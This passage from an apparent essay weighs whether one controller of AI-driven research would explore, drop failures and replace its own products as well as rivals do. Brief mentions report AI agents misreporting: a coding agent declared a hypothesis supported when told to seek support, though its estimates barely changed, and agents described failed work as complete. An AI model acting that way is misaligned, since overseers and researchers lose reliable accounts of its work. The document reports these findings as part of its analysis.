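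He finds a milder version of the pattern elsewhere. By 1980 Japanese autoworkers were 17 percent more productive than American ones, and about two thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving processes. Japan stalled when innovation shifted to software. French planning and Italian state-owned companies helped their countries catch up after the war, but did not suit rapid and uncertain change. In the United States, by contrast, antitrust policy opened markets to newcomers by breaking up AT&T and making IBM unbundle its products.

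The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of Frey's book *How Progress Ends* describes a tension between exploring new technologies, which decentralization encourages, and spreading them widely, which takes a bureaucracy. Frey does not argue that central direction always fails. AlphaFold fits this account fairly well, since DeepMind concentrated its effort on a problem that a decentralized field had already defined.

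These cases are weaker evidence about a single controller than they first appear. Japan had several competing carmakers, and France and Italy had plenty of private firms. Only the Soviet Union came close to having one controller, but it differed from the United States in many other respects and had no cheap way to run thousands of experiments.

Later results have weakened Frey's evidence about AI. He noted that language models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5 percent on ARC, a test of reasoning, while a leaner method called program search scored more than 20 percent. Language models have since done far better on tests of this kind, and in 2026 they proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. In April he still said that AI's "era of scaling" was ending (World Economic Forum, *An Oxford professor on AI's potential for humanity*,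 2026). OpenAI's models have improved unusually fast at predicting text since February, though a backlog of new human ideas may explain part of that, which would fit his argument.

Frey also argued that a language model trained in 1633 would have upheld the view that the Sun circles the Earth. OpenAI's matrix multiplication result is a good reply, because it contradicted what many experts expected. The models could safely depart from expert opinion because they had a proof checker. Frey's worry is more serious in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly, because there is less to correct what a model learned from the literature.

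Frey's argument still holds on one point, however clever the models are. Under uncertainty, someone has to try things that seem likely to fail, even on the best available judgment. Frey reports that Chinese officials now pursue crude targets such as patent counts, that the registries have filled with low-value patents as a result, and that experiments by provincial governments have dwindled. Better AI would help those officials reach their targets faster, but it would not bring back the provinces' experiments.

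### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

The case for rivals depends on their exploring different things. If they all use similar AI, they might explore the same things even without a central controller.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. They represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then measured how much of that space samples of papers with and without AI covered. The papers that used AI covered 4.63 percent less than those that did not, and the gap appeared in more than 70 percent of about 200 subfields. AI work clustered in areas with plentiful data. A topic's popularity and its priority for funders explained almost none of the clustering.

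This doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the collection, and most used methods older than language models. Papers that share a method might also look alike even when their subjects differ. But *When AI Meets Science* (2026) partly tests that explanation. In most fields, the five most common topics' share of AI-based work was 20 percentage points higher than their share of other work. Papers that used other methods showed no such concentration compared with papers that reported no method.

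*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found much less change across science as a whole. Variety of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics after language models became popular in late 2022. It fell in computer science, but it had been falling almost steadily since well before then. Most of the apparent sharp drop in biology and medicine after 2022 disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 standard phrases about things like licensing and authors' roles.

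They measure the average difference between pairs of papers. Two randomly chosen papers have almost nothing in common, so the average could miss a few hundred laboratories converging on one idea. The studies are compatible if AI papers cluster around topics with rich data but are still too few to shift the average. That could change quickly as automated research grows.

AI can also draw researchers into neglected areas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hill and Stein, which found that after the release of AlphaFold 2, basic research increased on proteins that had previously lacked a known structure, relative to proteins that already had one. If AI is used where data are available, anyone who pays for new data can influence where it is used next. A controller or a public funder could do this deliberately.

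The evidence on originality is similarly mixed. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, analyzed over a million papers and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth on measures combining novelty with citations. Researchers who applied existing AI tools mostly combined known ideas in unusual ways, while those who adapted the AI to their problem introduced more new terms. AI may not have caused the difference in rankings, since better-funded or more ambitious scientists may have adopted it sooner.

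Ding and colleagues also cite evidence that proposals written with AI were more likely to win funding from the US National Institutes of Health, but differed less from earlier research. If the only funder preferred proposals similar to earlier research, scientists with unusual ones would have nowhere else to send them.

### Do different models have different ideas?

For automated research, what AI systems propose on their own matters more than what people did with AI in published papers. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers and identified a few earlier studies that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine language models the titles and summaries of those earlier studies and asked for a new idea.

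The models mostly proposed to connect existing work. Between 47 and 64 percent of their ideas, depending on the model, started from a gap between separate bodies of work, compared with 12 percent of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 23 to 39 percent of the models' ideas and 5 percent of the human ones. People more often proposed to explain a puzzle, measure something or test a limit.

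The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. Their first suggestions were compared with ideas that human authors had refined and reviewers had accepted, and the prompt asked for gaps across several papers, which encourages proposals to connect them. Still, models from five families showed the same tendency, so a laboratory that switched from one to another would not have avoided it.

Researchers disagree about how much variety a second model adds. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, but the rest compared time to pickpockets, glaciers and many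 other things.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the usual measure overstates how similar answers are. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas scored as nearly alike. The pairs in the original study scored that way two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety. This suggests that a careful user can get more varied answers from one model than it gives by default.

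*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes the human comparison that the earlier work lacked. On a scale where 1 means identical, repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models and 0.657 for answers from different people. Using several models therefore closed about half the gap between one model and a group of people.

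*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets and found that AI-generated product ideas were also less varied than human ones, though some of the AI ideas came from models as old as GPT-3. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a 19-study review that found variety fell slightly when people used AI, especially on tasks that gave them less freedom.

A study of data analysis points the other way. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied. Each agent attempted the question 20 times, with no memory of earlier attempts. OpenAI's Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams. Anthropic's Claude Code tried an average of 53 versions of the analysis per attempt, compared with about 16 for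 a human team.

But instructions could sway the conclusions even when methods varied. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, yet it declared the hypothesis supported in 90 percent of attempts, up from 10 percent. Someone who wrote every agent's instructions could therefore get a wide range of analyses with nearly the same conclusion.

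### Four copies and one source of data

The clearest example of a narrow search is a team of identical agents. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 to improve a small language model that had not been trained for conversation. The agents received computing power and public data but no research advice. In 104 hours, and for about $12,000, they raised the model's average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3. The version released by the model's developer scored 66.5.

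Within the first hour, all four agents had chosen the same collection of data as their main source. It made up 76 to 87 percent of the public data in each agent's first mixture. They looked at 43 of the 447 available collections and used 27. None ran a controlled comparison of their main source against another collection.

One agent noticed the problem at hour 36 and started again with different data. Its new model scored about 55 when the team's best scored about 62, and combining the two made the best model worse at logic. The agent dropped the new approach after one round of experiments. A second alternative ended the same way. The team's score had reached 60 within a day, but it rose only about seven points over the next three days.

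The shared choice may have been good, since the team matched a professional laboratory's result. But nobody can tell whether other data would have produced a better result, because the agents compared a new approach with one already improved for a day and a half. Zhou and colleagues ran only one such campaign and did not test a team of different models, which they think might converge less.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar behavior in other settings. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. In another, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and over half built one of the same two kinds of program. The agents could talk to one another but still ran into similar failures.

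A controller can design its system to keep agents from crowding into the same research directions. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a system that divides its agents into teams, each with its own direction. Other agents read the record of experiments, look for directions that no team has tested and move them up the queue. This should prevent the simplest kind of crowding, although the same models still draw up the list of directions.

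### How AI changes the choice of novelty

Even a scientist who could think of anything would still have to decide how far to go beyond what people already know. Economist Joshua Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, represents questions as points on a line. Questions that lie close together have similar answers, so each discovery also tells people something about its neighbors. A discovery at a distance *d* beyond the edge of existing knowledge is worth

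*d* − *d*²/(6*q*)

where *q* is the amount of uncertainty people will tolerate before they refuse to act on a guess. The second term is the penalty for leaving a wide, poorly understood gap behind.

The AI in Gans's model can fill gaps perfectly, but only up to a certain width, which he calls its range. For example, if a drug's effects at 10 and 50 milligrams are known, the AI can predict the effect at 30 but not at 100. When the new discovery lies within range, the penalty disappears and the discovery is worth *d*. The table shows what a scientist would choose if research cost almost nothing and *q* were 1.

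| AI's range | Distance the scientist chooses | Value of the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

A weak AI doesn't change how adventurous the scientist is. A moderate one makes the scientist less adventurous, because the scientist gains more by staying within the AI's range than by going further without help. A strong AI makes the scientist more adventurous than before. The drop in novelty with a moderate AI isn't a loss in itself, since the discovery is worth more, and it doesn't happen if research is expensive enough.

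In the model, a planner also has one advantage over independent scientists. Without AI, scientists take steps that are too short because they ignore how their discoveries will help later researchers. A planner who counted those benefits might prefer what Gans calls "moonshots". But once the AI's range exceeds the distance the planner would have chosen without AI, scientists acting for themselves choose the right amount of novelty, so in this model better AI weakens the case for a controller.

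The result depends on the assumption that AI can only fill gaps in what people know. OpenAI's proofs suggest that AI can now also go beyond that knowledge, at least in mathematics. The model also has only one typical scientist, so it can show how far researchers go but not whether they all go in the same direction.

Bazzichi and colleagues model competing firms and come closer to the opposite conclusion. In their model, firms choose how different the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often but earn more when they work. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps competitors, so each successful firm has less time before a rival displaces it. Under some conditions, firms try more distant combinations as AI takes over more research tasks, then turn to smaller improvements once it has taken over enough. If each innovation adds little enough to knowledge,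 a planner acting for society would choose more distant combinations than the firms do.

Competing laboratories can also crowd into popular research without AI. Suppose a cure for a common disease would earn $100 million and a cure for a neglected one $60 million. Two laboratories each have a 50 percent chance of finding whichever cure they try for, and if both find the same one, each gets half the reward on average. If one laboratory is already working on the common disease, the other can expect to earn $37.5 million by joining it or $30 million by working on the neglected disease, so it joins.

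Together they then expect $75 million, but they would have expected $80 million if they had worked on different diseases. A controller that owned both laboratories would split them. This is an advantage, but it requires the controller to have noticed the neglected disease and valued it correctly. A public prize of $16 million for curing that disease would also get the second laboratory to switch, because it would then expect $38 million from working on it.

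### Who decides how varied the search is?

Rivals lose much of their value as separate judges if they rent the same model. With the earlier figures, ten companies that all followed one AI's advice about which projects to fund would accept 60 percent of good projects, just as one company would. A controller would search more widely than those ten companies combined if it bought three independent models and accepted any project that at least one of them recommended. It would then accept 94 percent of good projects, along with 49 percent of bad ones.

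Real models are less independent than that. In the study described earlier, nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones, and two independent judges would accept 84 percent of good projects and 36 percent of bad ones. This limit applies to both the controller and its rivals if they choose from the same few models.

But companies that rent the same model can ask it different questions. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates research teams that each make a series of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to test a drug on a particular animal. The value of one decision can depend on several others, so a choice that helps one team may hurt another. Teams can experiment, copy a successful neighbor or ask an AI for advice.

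Giving every team the same AI advice helped only if the teams used it in moderation and could largely separate the AI's part of the problem from the rest. Otherwise the teams settled too early on similar solutions and did worse in the long run. Choosing at random among several good recommendations helped only when the problem could be separated in this way. Advice that took account of each team's other decisions preserved more variety and helped in a wider range of cases.

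Rivals already work in somewhat different circumstances, because each has its own data, equipment and customers to tell the model about. A controller could deliberately vary its teams' circumstances, but it would then have to resist standardizing them, even though shared records and equipment are among the main sources of savings from centralization.

A single controller would also have to decide how long to continue an unpromising approach. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, all four agents used the same six tests, and both attempts to do something different ended because of those tests. Separate teams under one controller could easily have the same problem. A rival that trusts a different test can ignore the leader's score until its own money runs out.

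To get the same protection, a controller would have to give some teams budgets it couldn't withdraw and let them work on projects that its best AI rated as worthless. Governments already do something similar when they fund universities and let them choose what to research. But the controller would direct less of the search as it handed over more of its budget on those terms.

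## Would one controller abandon failures and replace its own products?

A team whose budget nobody can withdraw can pursue an unpopular idea, but it can also waste money on a bad one and then ask for more. The controller would need to cap each budget and refuse to raise the cap. Refusing is hard because, by the time a project has clearly gone wrong, finishing it may be worth the extra money.

### Why a single funder rescues bad projects

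Suppose a controller has spent $1 million on a project that has turned out badly. Another $1 million would finish it, and the result would be worth $1.2 million. The first million is gone either way, so the controller gains $200,000 by continuing. In total, though, the project costs $2 million and returns $1.2 million, so the controller loses $800,000 and should never have started it.

The controller can't recognize such a project at the outset, but the person proposing it often can. If project leaders expect a rescue, even those with bad ideas will apply, because a rescue lets them keep their staff and reputation for longer. If good projects each cost $1 million and return $1.5 million, 20 of them gain $10 million. Suppose the prospect of rescue also attracts 30 bad projects, which together lose $24 million. If the controller could convincingly threaten to stop bad projects, their leaders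 wouldn't apply, and it would keep the $10 million.

János Kornai called this problem the soft budget constraint after seeing socialist firms ignore their losses because they knew the state would cover them. Most explanations were political, such as the state's wish to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a funder who cares only about profit can have the same problem, since the rescue is profitable once the project needs it. A funder who also counts the benefit to the project's leader does worse, because it will rescue some projects that return less than the second million.

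### How a second funder makes the threat believable

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a threat to stop a struggling project becomes believable when the first funder has run out of money and must bring in a second. The first funder can improve the project's chances by supervising it closely, but the second funder can't see how closely it does so.

Suppose the project above pays $3 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and that supervision that gives it a chance *a* of success costs 1.875*a*² million dollars. A funder who owns the whole project maximizes expected profit by supervising enough for an 80 percent chance of success. The expected payment is then $2.4 million and supervision costs $1.2 million, which leaves the $1.2 million in the example.

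Now suppose a second funder has to supply the last $1 million. If it expects an 80 percent chance of success, it needs $1.25 million from a successful project to break even on average. The first funder would keep only $1.75 million, so it would supervise less, and the chance of success would fall to 47 percent. A second funder who foresees this will ask for $2.14 million. But then the first funder has less reason to supervise, the chance falls to 23 percent, and the second funder would need about $4.4 million, which is more than the project can pay. The two funders can't agree on terms, so the project ends, as its leader could have predicted before applying.

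Guo, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm*, reach a similar result without assuming that anyone is short of money. In their example, a drug company and a venture capital firm have jointly paid for a gene therapy for heart disease that has gone wrong. They could rescue it for 109 units of money, either by combining it with older technology or by narrowing it to fewer patients. Narrowing is the right choice here and would return 110 or 112, depending on demand, so a single owner who knew all the facts would go ahead.

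However, only the drug company knows the demand, and only the investor knows what the technology costs. When demand is strong, the drug company would get 48 from the combined therapy and 47 from the narrower one, even though the combined therapy would return only 88 in total. It therefore has a reason to understate demand, so the investor can't rely on its figures. If the partners chose without reliable figures and had a 70 percent chance of picking the right plan, they would get back between 101 and 105 on average. That is less than the rescue costs, so they stop.

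In both models, an advantage of centralization becomes a weakness, because a controller with plenty of money and complete information can nearly always find a way to get something out of a failing project. Dividing the controller into several funding departments would help only if the departments really could not share money or information. Large private companies have the same problem with their own projects, so competition between a few rich firms might not solve it either.

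### Good projects that take too long

Funders who can't rescue bad projects also have trouble continuing good ones that pay off slowly. Suppose the leaders of the 20 good projects could instead attempt projects that take twice as long, cost $2 million and return $3 million, for a gain of $1 million each instead of $500,000. If they expect their funders to run out of money halfway, they will choose the quicker projects.

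Dewatripont and Maskin find that an economy can settle into having either small funders and quick projects or large funders and slow projects, some of them bad. The second pattern can be better for everyone. With 20 slow, good projects and ten bad ones, the funders gain $20 million and lose $8 million, for a net gain of $12 million, compared with $10 million from quick projects alone. With 30 bad projects, they would lose money overall. Dewatripont and Maskin thought this might help explain why German and Japanese companies, which borrowed more from banks, seemed to plan further ahead than American and British ones.

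This is a serious argument for a rich, patient controller. DeepMind's team could take its long detour into the physics of protein folding partly because its owner, Google, had the money to wait. But such an owner will also wait for projects that never succeed.

### Choosing carefully at the start

A controller that finds it hard to stop projects can try to start only good ones. *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies* (Qian and Xu, 1992) argues that centralized economies use bureaucratic approval for this reason. This screening limits the damage from bad projects, but it also delays innovation and rejects promising projects, because it is usually too early to tell whether a new idea will work.

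The controller also starts fewer attempts at the same problem, since each one might become a project it can't end. If each independent attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, ten attempts give an 89 percent chance that at least one works, while three give 49 percent. Qian and Xu find that the shortfall in attempts is larger when projects are small and likely to fail. They think this helps explain why centralized economies failed in computers. Competing firms duplicate some of each other's work, but in Qian and Xu's model the benefit of stopping bad projects can outweigh that waste.

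Advance screening works best when experts can predict what will succeed. In Guo and colleagues' model, an uncertain project is better under several owners, but one owner is better when the outcome is fairly certain, because there is little need to stop the project and sharing ownership has drawbacks. Guo and colleagues therefore expect central direction to do little harm to research in steel, chemicals and machine building. They report that centralized economies were reasonably good at improving processes and imitating products in those industries.

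The distinction is also useful for directed breakthroughs, although a clear goal does not guarantee a predictable route. Everyone agreed on what a correct protein structure was, but for decades experts could not have said which method would find it. A committee in 2010 that funded only the approach that looked most promising would probably have chosen the wrong one.

### Kornai's list

Kornai collected 87 revolutionary innovations from the period after the Soviet Union's founding. Guo and colleagues report that 86 of them came from capitalist economies, but the published version of their paper, *Disruptive innovation and R&D ownership structures*, says all 87 did. The disputed case may be synthetic rubber, which the Soviet Union was making in a large plant by the early 1930s. In the abstract of *Innovation and Dynamism*, Kornai limits the claim to civilian products and says socialism produced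 new military products at most.

Luck can't explain a gap this large. If each of the 87 innovations had a one-in-ten chance of coming from a socialist country, we would expect about nine socialist innovations, and the chance of seeing one or none would be roughly 0.1 percent.

The count is much weaker evidence about why the gap arose. Kornai chose the list himself and left out military products, the field where the Soviet Union tried hardest. Most socialist countries started out poorer than the leading capitalist ones. Capitalist governments also paid for much of the research behind some famous innovations, including the internet. A country that lags behind may sensibly copy foreign products instead of inventing its own, so a low count partly reflects an option that Soviet planners had and a controller with no rivals would not.

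Kornai's explanation covers more than soft budgets. In capitalist economies, he argued, entrepreneurs start the research, face tough competition, run many experiments in parallel, and can become very rich. Under socialism, the government took the initiative, funding was rigid, and successful innovators earned little extra. We can't tell from this list alone which differences mattered most.

### A test with new drugs

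Guo and colleagues looked for more systematic evidence in the drug industry. They counted 612 new molecular entities (drugs whose active ingredient is not a version of an existing one) that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 1998 to 2018. American firms accounted for 56 percent of them, and no company from a current or former socialist economy had any.

That comparison credits each drug to the country where the company has its headquarters, which may not be where the drug was discovered. The malaria drug Coartem, approved in 2009, belongs to the Swiss company Novartis, but its ingredients came from a secret research program that the Chinese government began in 1967. The comparison also counts only one American regulator's approvals, so it largely misses drugs developed for other markets.

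The main test by Guo and colleagues compares the 271 drug companies that won at least one of these approvals with one another. For each company and year, they counted the research alliances the company had formed between five and ten years earlier, usually with smaller biotechnology companies. The count averaged 27 in years when a company won an approval and six in other years.

After adjusting for the year, the firm and whether its shares were publicly traded, ten more alliances were associated with a 1.9 percentage point higher chance of a drug approval that year, a noticeable difference given that the average chance was about 9 percent. The paper also reports 0.16 more drugs per firm, but that seems to misread the coefficient. In this kind of model, a coefficient of 0.16 means about 17 percent more drugs, or roughly 0.02 more a year for the average firm.

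Among publicly traded firms, the 17 percent shrinks to about 6 percent after also adjusting for size, profits and research spending. One reason is probably that larger firms, which won more approvals, also formed more alliances. The change in sample may also account for some of the drop.

These results fit the theory but don't test its central claim, because Guo and colleagues have no data on whether alliances ended bad projects sooner than internal teams did. Alliances might help simply because they give a firm more attempts, or because good firms attract good partners. The sample also includes only firms with at least one approved drug, so it leaves out those that formed alliances and never succeeded. The evidence that ownership affects the decision to stop a project therefore comes mostly from the models and the experience of socialist economies.

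### Who has a reason to replace a product that works?

A controller must also be willing to replace products that are doing well. In a 1962 essay on invention, Kenneth Arrow explained why a monopolist may not be. In what is called the replacement effect, a newcomer gains all the profit from an invention, but a monopolist gains only the increase over the profit it already had.

Suppose buyers would buy 100 − *P* units of a product at a price of *P* dollars. Each unit costs $60 to make, and an invention would cut the cost to $10. A monopolist sells 20 units at $80 before the invention and 45 units at $55 after it. If competing firms already sell the product at $60, a newcomer with the invention can also charge $55 and take the whole market.

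| Who decides | Benefit before | Benefit after | Gain from the invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monopolist | $400 | $2,025 | $1,625 |
| A newcomer to a competitive industry | $0 | $2,025 | $2,025 |
| A controller that sells at cost and counts the benefit to buyers | $800 | $4,050 | $3,250 |

If the research costs $1,800, the monopolist won't do it and the newcomer will. The controller in the last row has the strongest reason to pay, as Arrow recognized, because its goal includes gains to buyers that profit leaves out. The replacement effect therefore counts against a profit-seeking controller, such as an AI company, but not against a state that actually puts buyers first. The people running a state's factories might still resist new products, which disrupt their work and, according to Kornai, bring them little reward.

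Even a monopolist will innovate if it fears that someone else will do so first. In the example, a newcomer with the invention would destroy the monopolist's existing $400 profit. The monopolist would therefore be choosing between $2,025 and nothing, which gives it as much reason to pay for the research as the newcomer has. But a controller that has absorbed or excluded everyone else faces no such threat, so it can keep the old product for as long as it likes.

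Bell, the American telephone monopoly, seems to have held back an invention in the 1930s to protect its telephone business. Its researchers had built a working answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. In *Suppressing Innovation*, the historian Mark Clark (1993) found that Bell's managers kept such machines off the market because they feared people would use the telephone less if their calls might be recorded. Bell's laboratory later invented the transistor, so a monopolist can evidently fund excellent research and still refuse to sell some of the results.

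### Two discoveries that one owner controlled

When one owner holds a discovery, other people may be unable to build on it. Bell's patents offer a rare chance to measure this effect. In 1956, Bell settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all of its existing patents without royalties. These nearly 8,000 patents covered far more than telephones.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. They compared these counts with those for patents of the same age, in the same technology, that had been cited equally often before the case began. They estimated that follow-on innovation rose by about 17 percent in the first five years, mostly because of young and small companies.

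All of the increase came from outside telecommunications. Bell still ran the telephone network and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so a rival with a better switch had almost nobody to sell it to. The settlement also kept Bell out of other businesses, which may have encouraged companies there to invest. Access to a discovery apparently helps other companies little unless they can also reach customers. A controller that published every result but owned every market might see as little follow-on innovation as Bell's own industry did.

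The other case is the race to sequence the human genome between the company Celera and the publicly funded Human Genome Project. When Celera sequenced a gene first, it could restrict the data and charge companies for using it until the public project sequenced the same gene, which took two years at most. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams compared about 1,700 of these genes with genes that had been public from the start.

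Williams found that Celera's hold reduced later research and product development, such as tests for genetic diseases, by 20 to 30 percent. The public project might have sequenced the more interesting genes first, which would exaggerate the effect. But she found a similar pattern when she followed the same genes over time as they became public. The gap also outlasted Celera's control, perhaps because researchers who had started work on other genes had no reason to switch.

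Ownership doesn't always have this effect. In a 2019 study, Bhaven Sampat and Williams found that patents on human genes had no important effect on follow-on research. A patent has to describe the invention publicly, whereas Celera restricted access to its data. The terms of access to a discovery may therefore matter more than whether someone owns it. A public rival ended Celera's control within two years, but a sole controller could keep its data closed for as long as it wanted.

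### What changes when AI does the research?

Automation can make bad projects easier to stop by exposing them earlier. In the first example, the controller discovered the problem after spending $1 million of the $2 million. If it had discovered the problem after spending $500,000, finishing would have cost another $1.5 million for a result worth $1.2 million, and it would have stopped without outside discipline. It would continue only if it discovered the problem after spending more than $800,000.

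So the soft budget constraint should matter least where AI can run small, quick tests. An experiment on a language model can fail within hours, before anyone has invested much. The problem remains in drug development, because a medicine may look good until a large trial has used up most of the money.

Lower costs would only partly solve the problem. If AI halved the cost of both stages, the same project would cost $1 million and return $1.2 million, so it would no longer lose money. But a project that returned $600,000 would now lose money overall, yet once the first $500,000 was spent, the controller would gain by spending the second. Each mistake would lose less, though a controller with cheap AI labor would probably run many more projects.

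AI researchers also have no careers to protect. A human team may hide bad news to keep its jobs, while a controller can switch off an AI team and give its computers to another. That removes one of the main reasons people propose bad projects in Dewatripont and Maskin's model. But AI agents' reports can still be false, and agents have often described failed work as complete. They can also give up too early, as both agents did in the six-day research test.

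Even when AI does the research, the people in charge still have careers and reputations to protect. Suppose a government has promised a cure for Alzheimer's disease by 2035 and built laboratories for one approach. If its AI reports that the approach will probably fail, the officials who made the promise have to decide whether to believe it. They could require in advance that software end any project whose chance of success falls below a set level. But officials who can write that rule can usually change it, and they will want to when a failing project seems worth rescuing. An outside body could enforce the rule, but then the government would no longer decide by itself which research continues.

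Better information could ease the problem or worsen it. If AI could recognize bad projects when people proposed them, funders wouldn't need to threaten to abandon failures. It can't yet do this reliably, at least for proposals in AI safety research. But if AI mainly gets better at finding uses for failing projects, a controller will rescue more of them. Competing funders might also rescue more. In the models, the second funder refuses to pay because it can't check what the first one has done, and an AI that audited the project for both would remove that obstacle.

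Automation weakens the replacement effect when research costs deter a monopolist from innovating. In the earlier example, a monopolist would not pay $1,800 for an invention that raised its profit by $1,625, but it would pay $500. Cheap research doesn't help when selling the new product would reduce total profit. Suppose a new treatment would earn $80 million and destroy $100 million of profit from an older one. A newcomer would sell it, but a company that controlled both would lose $20 million by doing so, even if its AI had discovered the new treatment for free.

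## Is automated discovery concentrating economic power?

A company can keep a treatment that would hurt its own sales off the market only if nobody else can discover and sell it. So far, no company or government has that kind of control over a whole field. But a few AI companies own the most capable research systems, and the US government is building a shared platform for AI-driven science. One of those companies or the government could gain such control if it built a large lead and then kept others out.

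### How could an AI company keep discovery for itself?

The simplest way for an AI company to gain economic power from automated discovery would be to delay selling its best model. If it used the model privately for six months, it could search for drugs or materials that its customers would otherwise have looked for. OpenAI used an unreleased model on the Navier–Stokes equations, which brought it mostly prestige because anyone may use a theorem. But a company could patent a battery material found this way.

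Companies also guard their methods, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence about its research speed.

Another way is to keep more computing power for internal use. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centers, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on other companies for theirs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how they allocate computing power. If the share that serves customers kept falling, outsiders would have an early sign that a developer was prioritizing internal use over selling to customers, though a rough one, because research computing also goes into models that the company later sells.

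A company can also set up its own drug or materials business. Google's parent, Alphabet, has gone furthest with Isomorphic Labs, but other groups soon matched AlphaFold 3, and Isomorphic still has to test its drugs in patients. OpenAI has shown that its models can design proteins that bind to a target, but running a drug company requires much more than that.

An AI company could also take a share of the proceeds from discoveries its customers make. In January 2026, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote that licensing, intellectual-property agreements and prices based on results would let the company share in the value its models create in fields such as drug discovery. Isomorphic's agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis already tie most of the possible payment to later success.

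An AI company that takes a share of its customers' revenue from discoveries can stop useful research. Suppose a project costs a customer $80 million and would bring in $100 million. If the AI company takes 10 percent of the revenue, the customer still makes $10 million. If it takes 25 percent, the customer would lose $5 million, so it drops the project. Competition between AI companies should keep the percentage down. Taking a share of the revenue doesn't give the AI company control over the research, since the customer still chooses the projects. That would change if the company accepted only the projects it liked and no other supplier had a comparable model.

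### The Genesis Mission

The US government's effort is called the Genesis Mission. The executive order that created it, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares it to the Manhattan Project and puts the Department of Energy in charge. The department is to build one platform that combines supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, and laboratories where AI directs the experiments.

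The order required the energy secretary to list at least 20 national challenges in areas such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and critical materials, and to update the list every year. Participating agencies are to use the platform for research on those challenges, and the president's science adviser is to help them avoid duplicating one another's work.

So the government chooses the goals, supplies many of the tools and tries to prevent repetition, much as a controller would. But the order does not give it ownership of the results. It calls for later policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, including for discoveries from AI-directed experiments. Those policies will strongly affect whether the government acts as a controller or only as a large common funder.

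At present the mission looks more like a common funder. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it, and it covered 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that companies took part in more of the first awards than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits did.

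In October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) announced 12 more awards, larger than the earlier ones, totaling $159 million, or about $13 million each. The lead institutions include Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the physics laboratory Fermilab and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems. A team led by the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that AI models can train on it, as AlphaFold trained on the Protein Data Bank. The government can pay for such a database without deciding what scientists do with it.

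The mission also depends on private suppliers. Eleven companies have promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, $500 million from its rival AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Wilkinson lists Anthropic and Google among the other contributors. These contributions give scientists access to some of the best AI, but they could also make government research dependent on companies the government may need to regulate, although competition between several of them lessens that risk.

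The Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). That would take growth of about 7 percent a year, and one year is too short to tell whether the mission will achieve it. For months, Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has been asking Congress for more money (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

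The White House's senior science adviser said in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, as Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. Zhang notes that Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. Either way, if the mission grows while other programs shrink, scientists whose questions are not on the list of challenges will have fewer places to apply, and the country could drift toward a single funder without anyone planning it.

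### What stops a leader from getting away?

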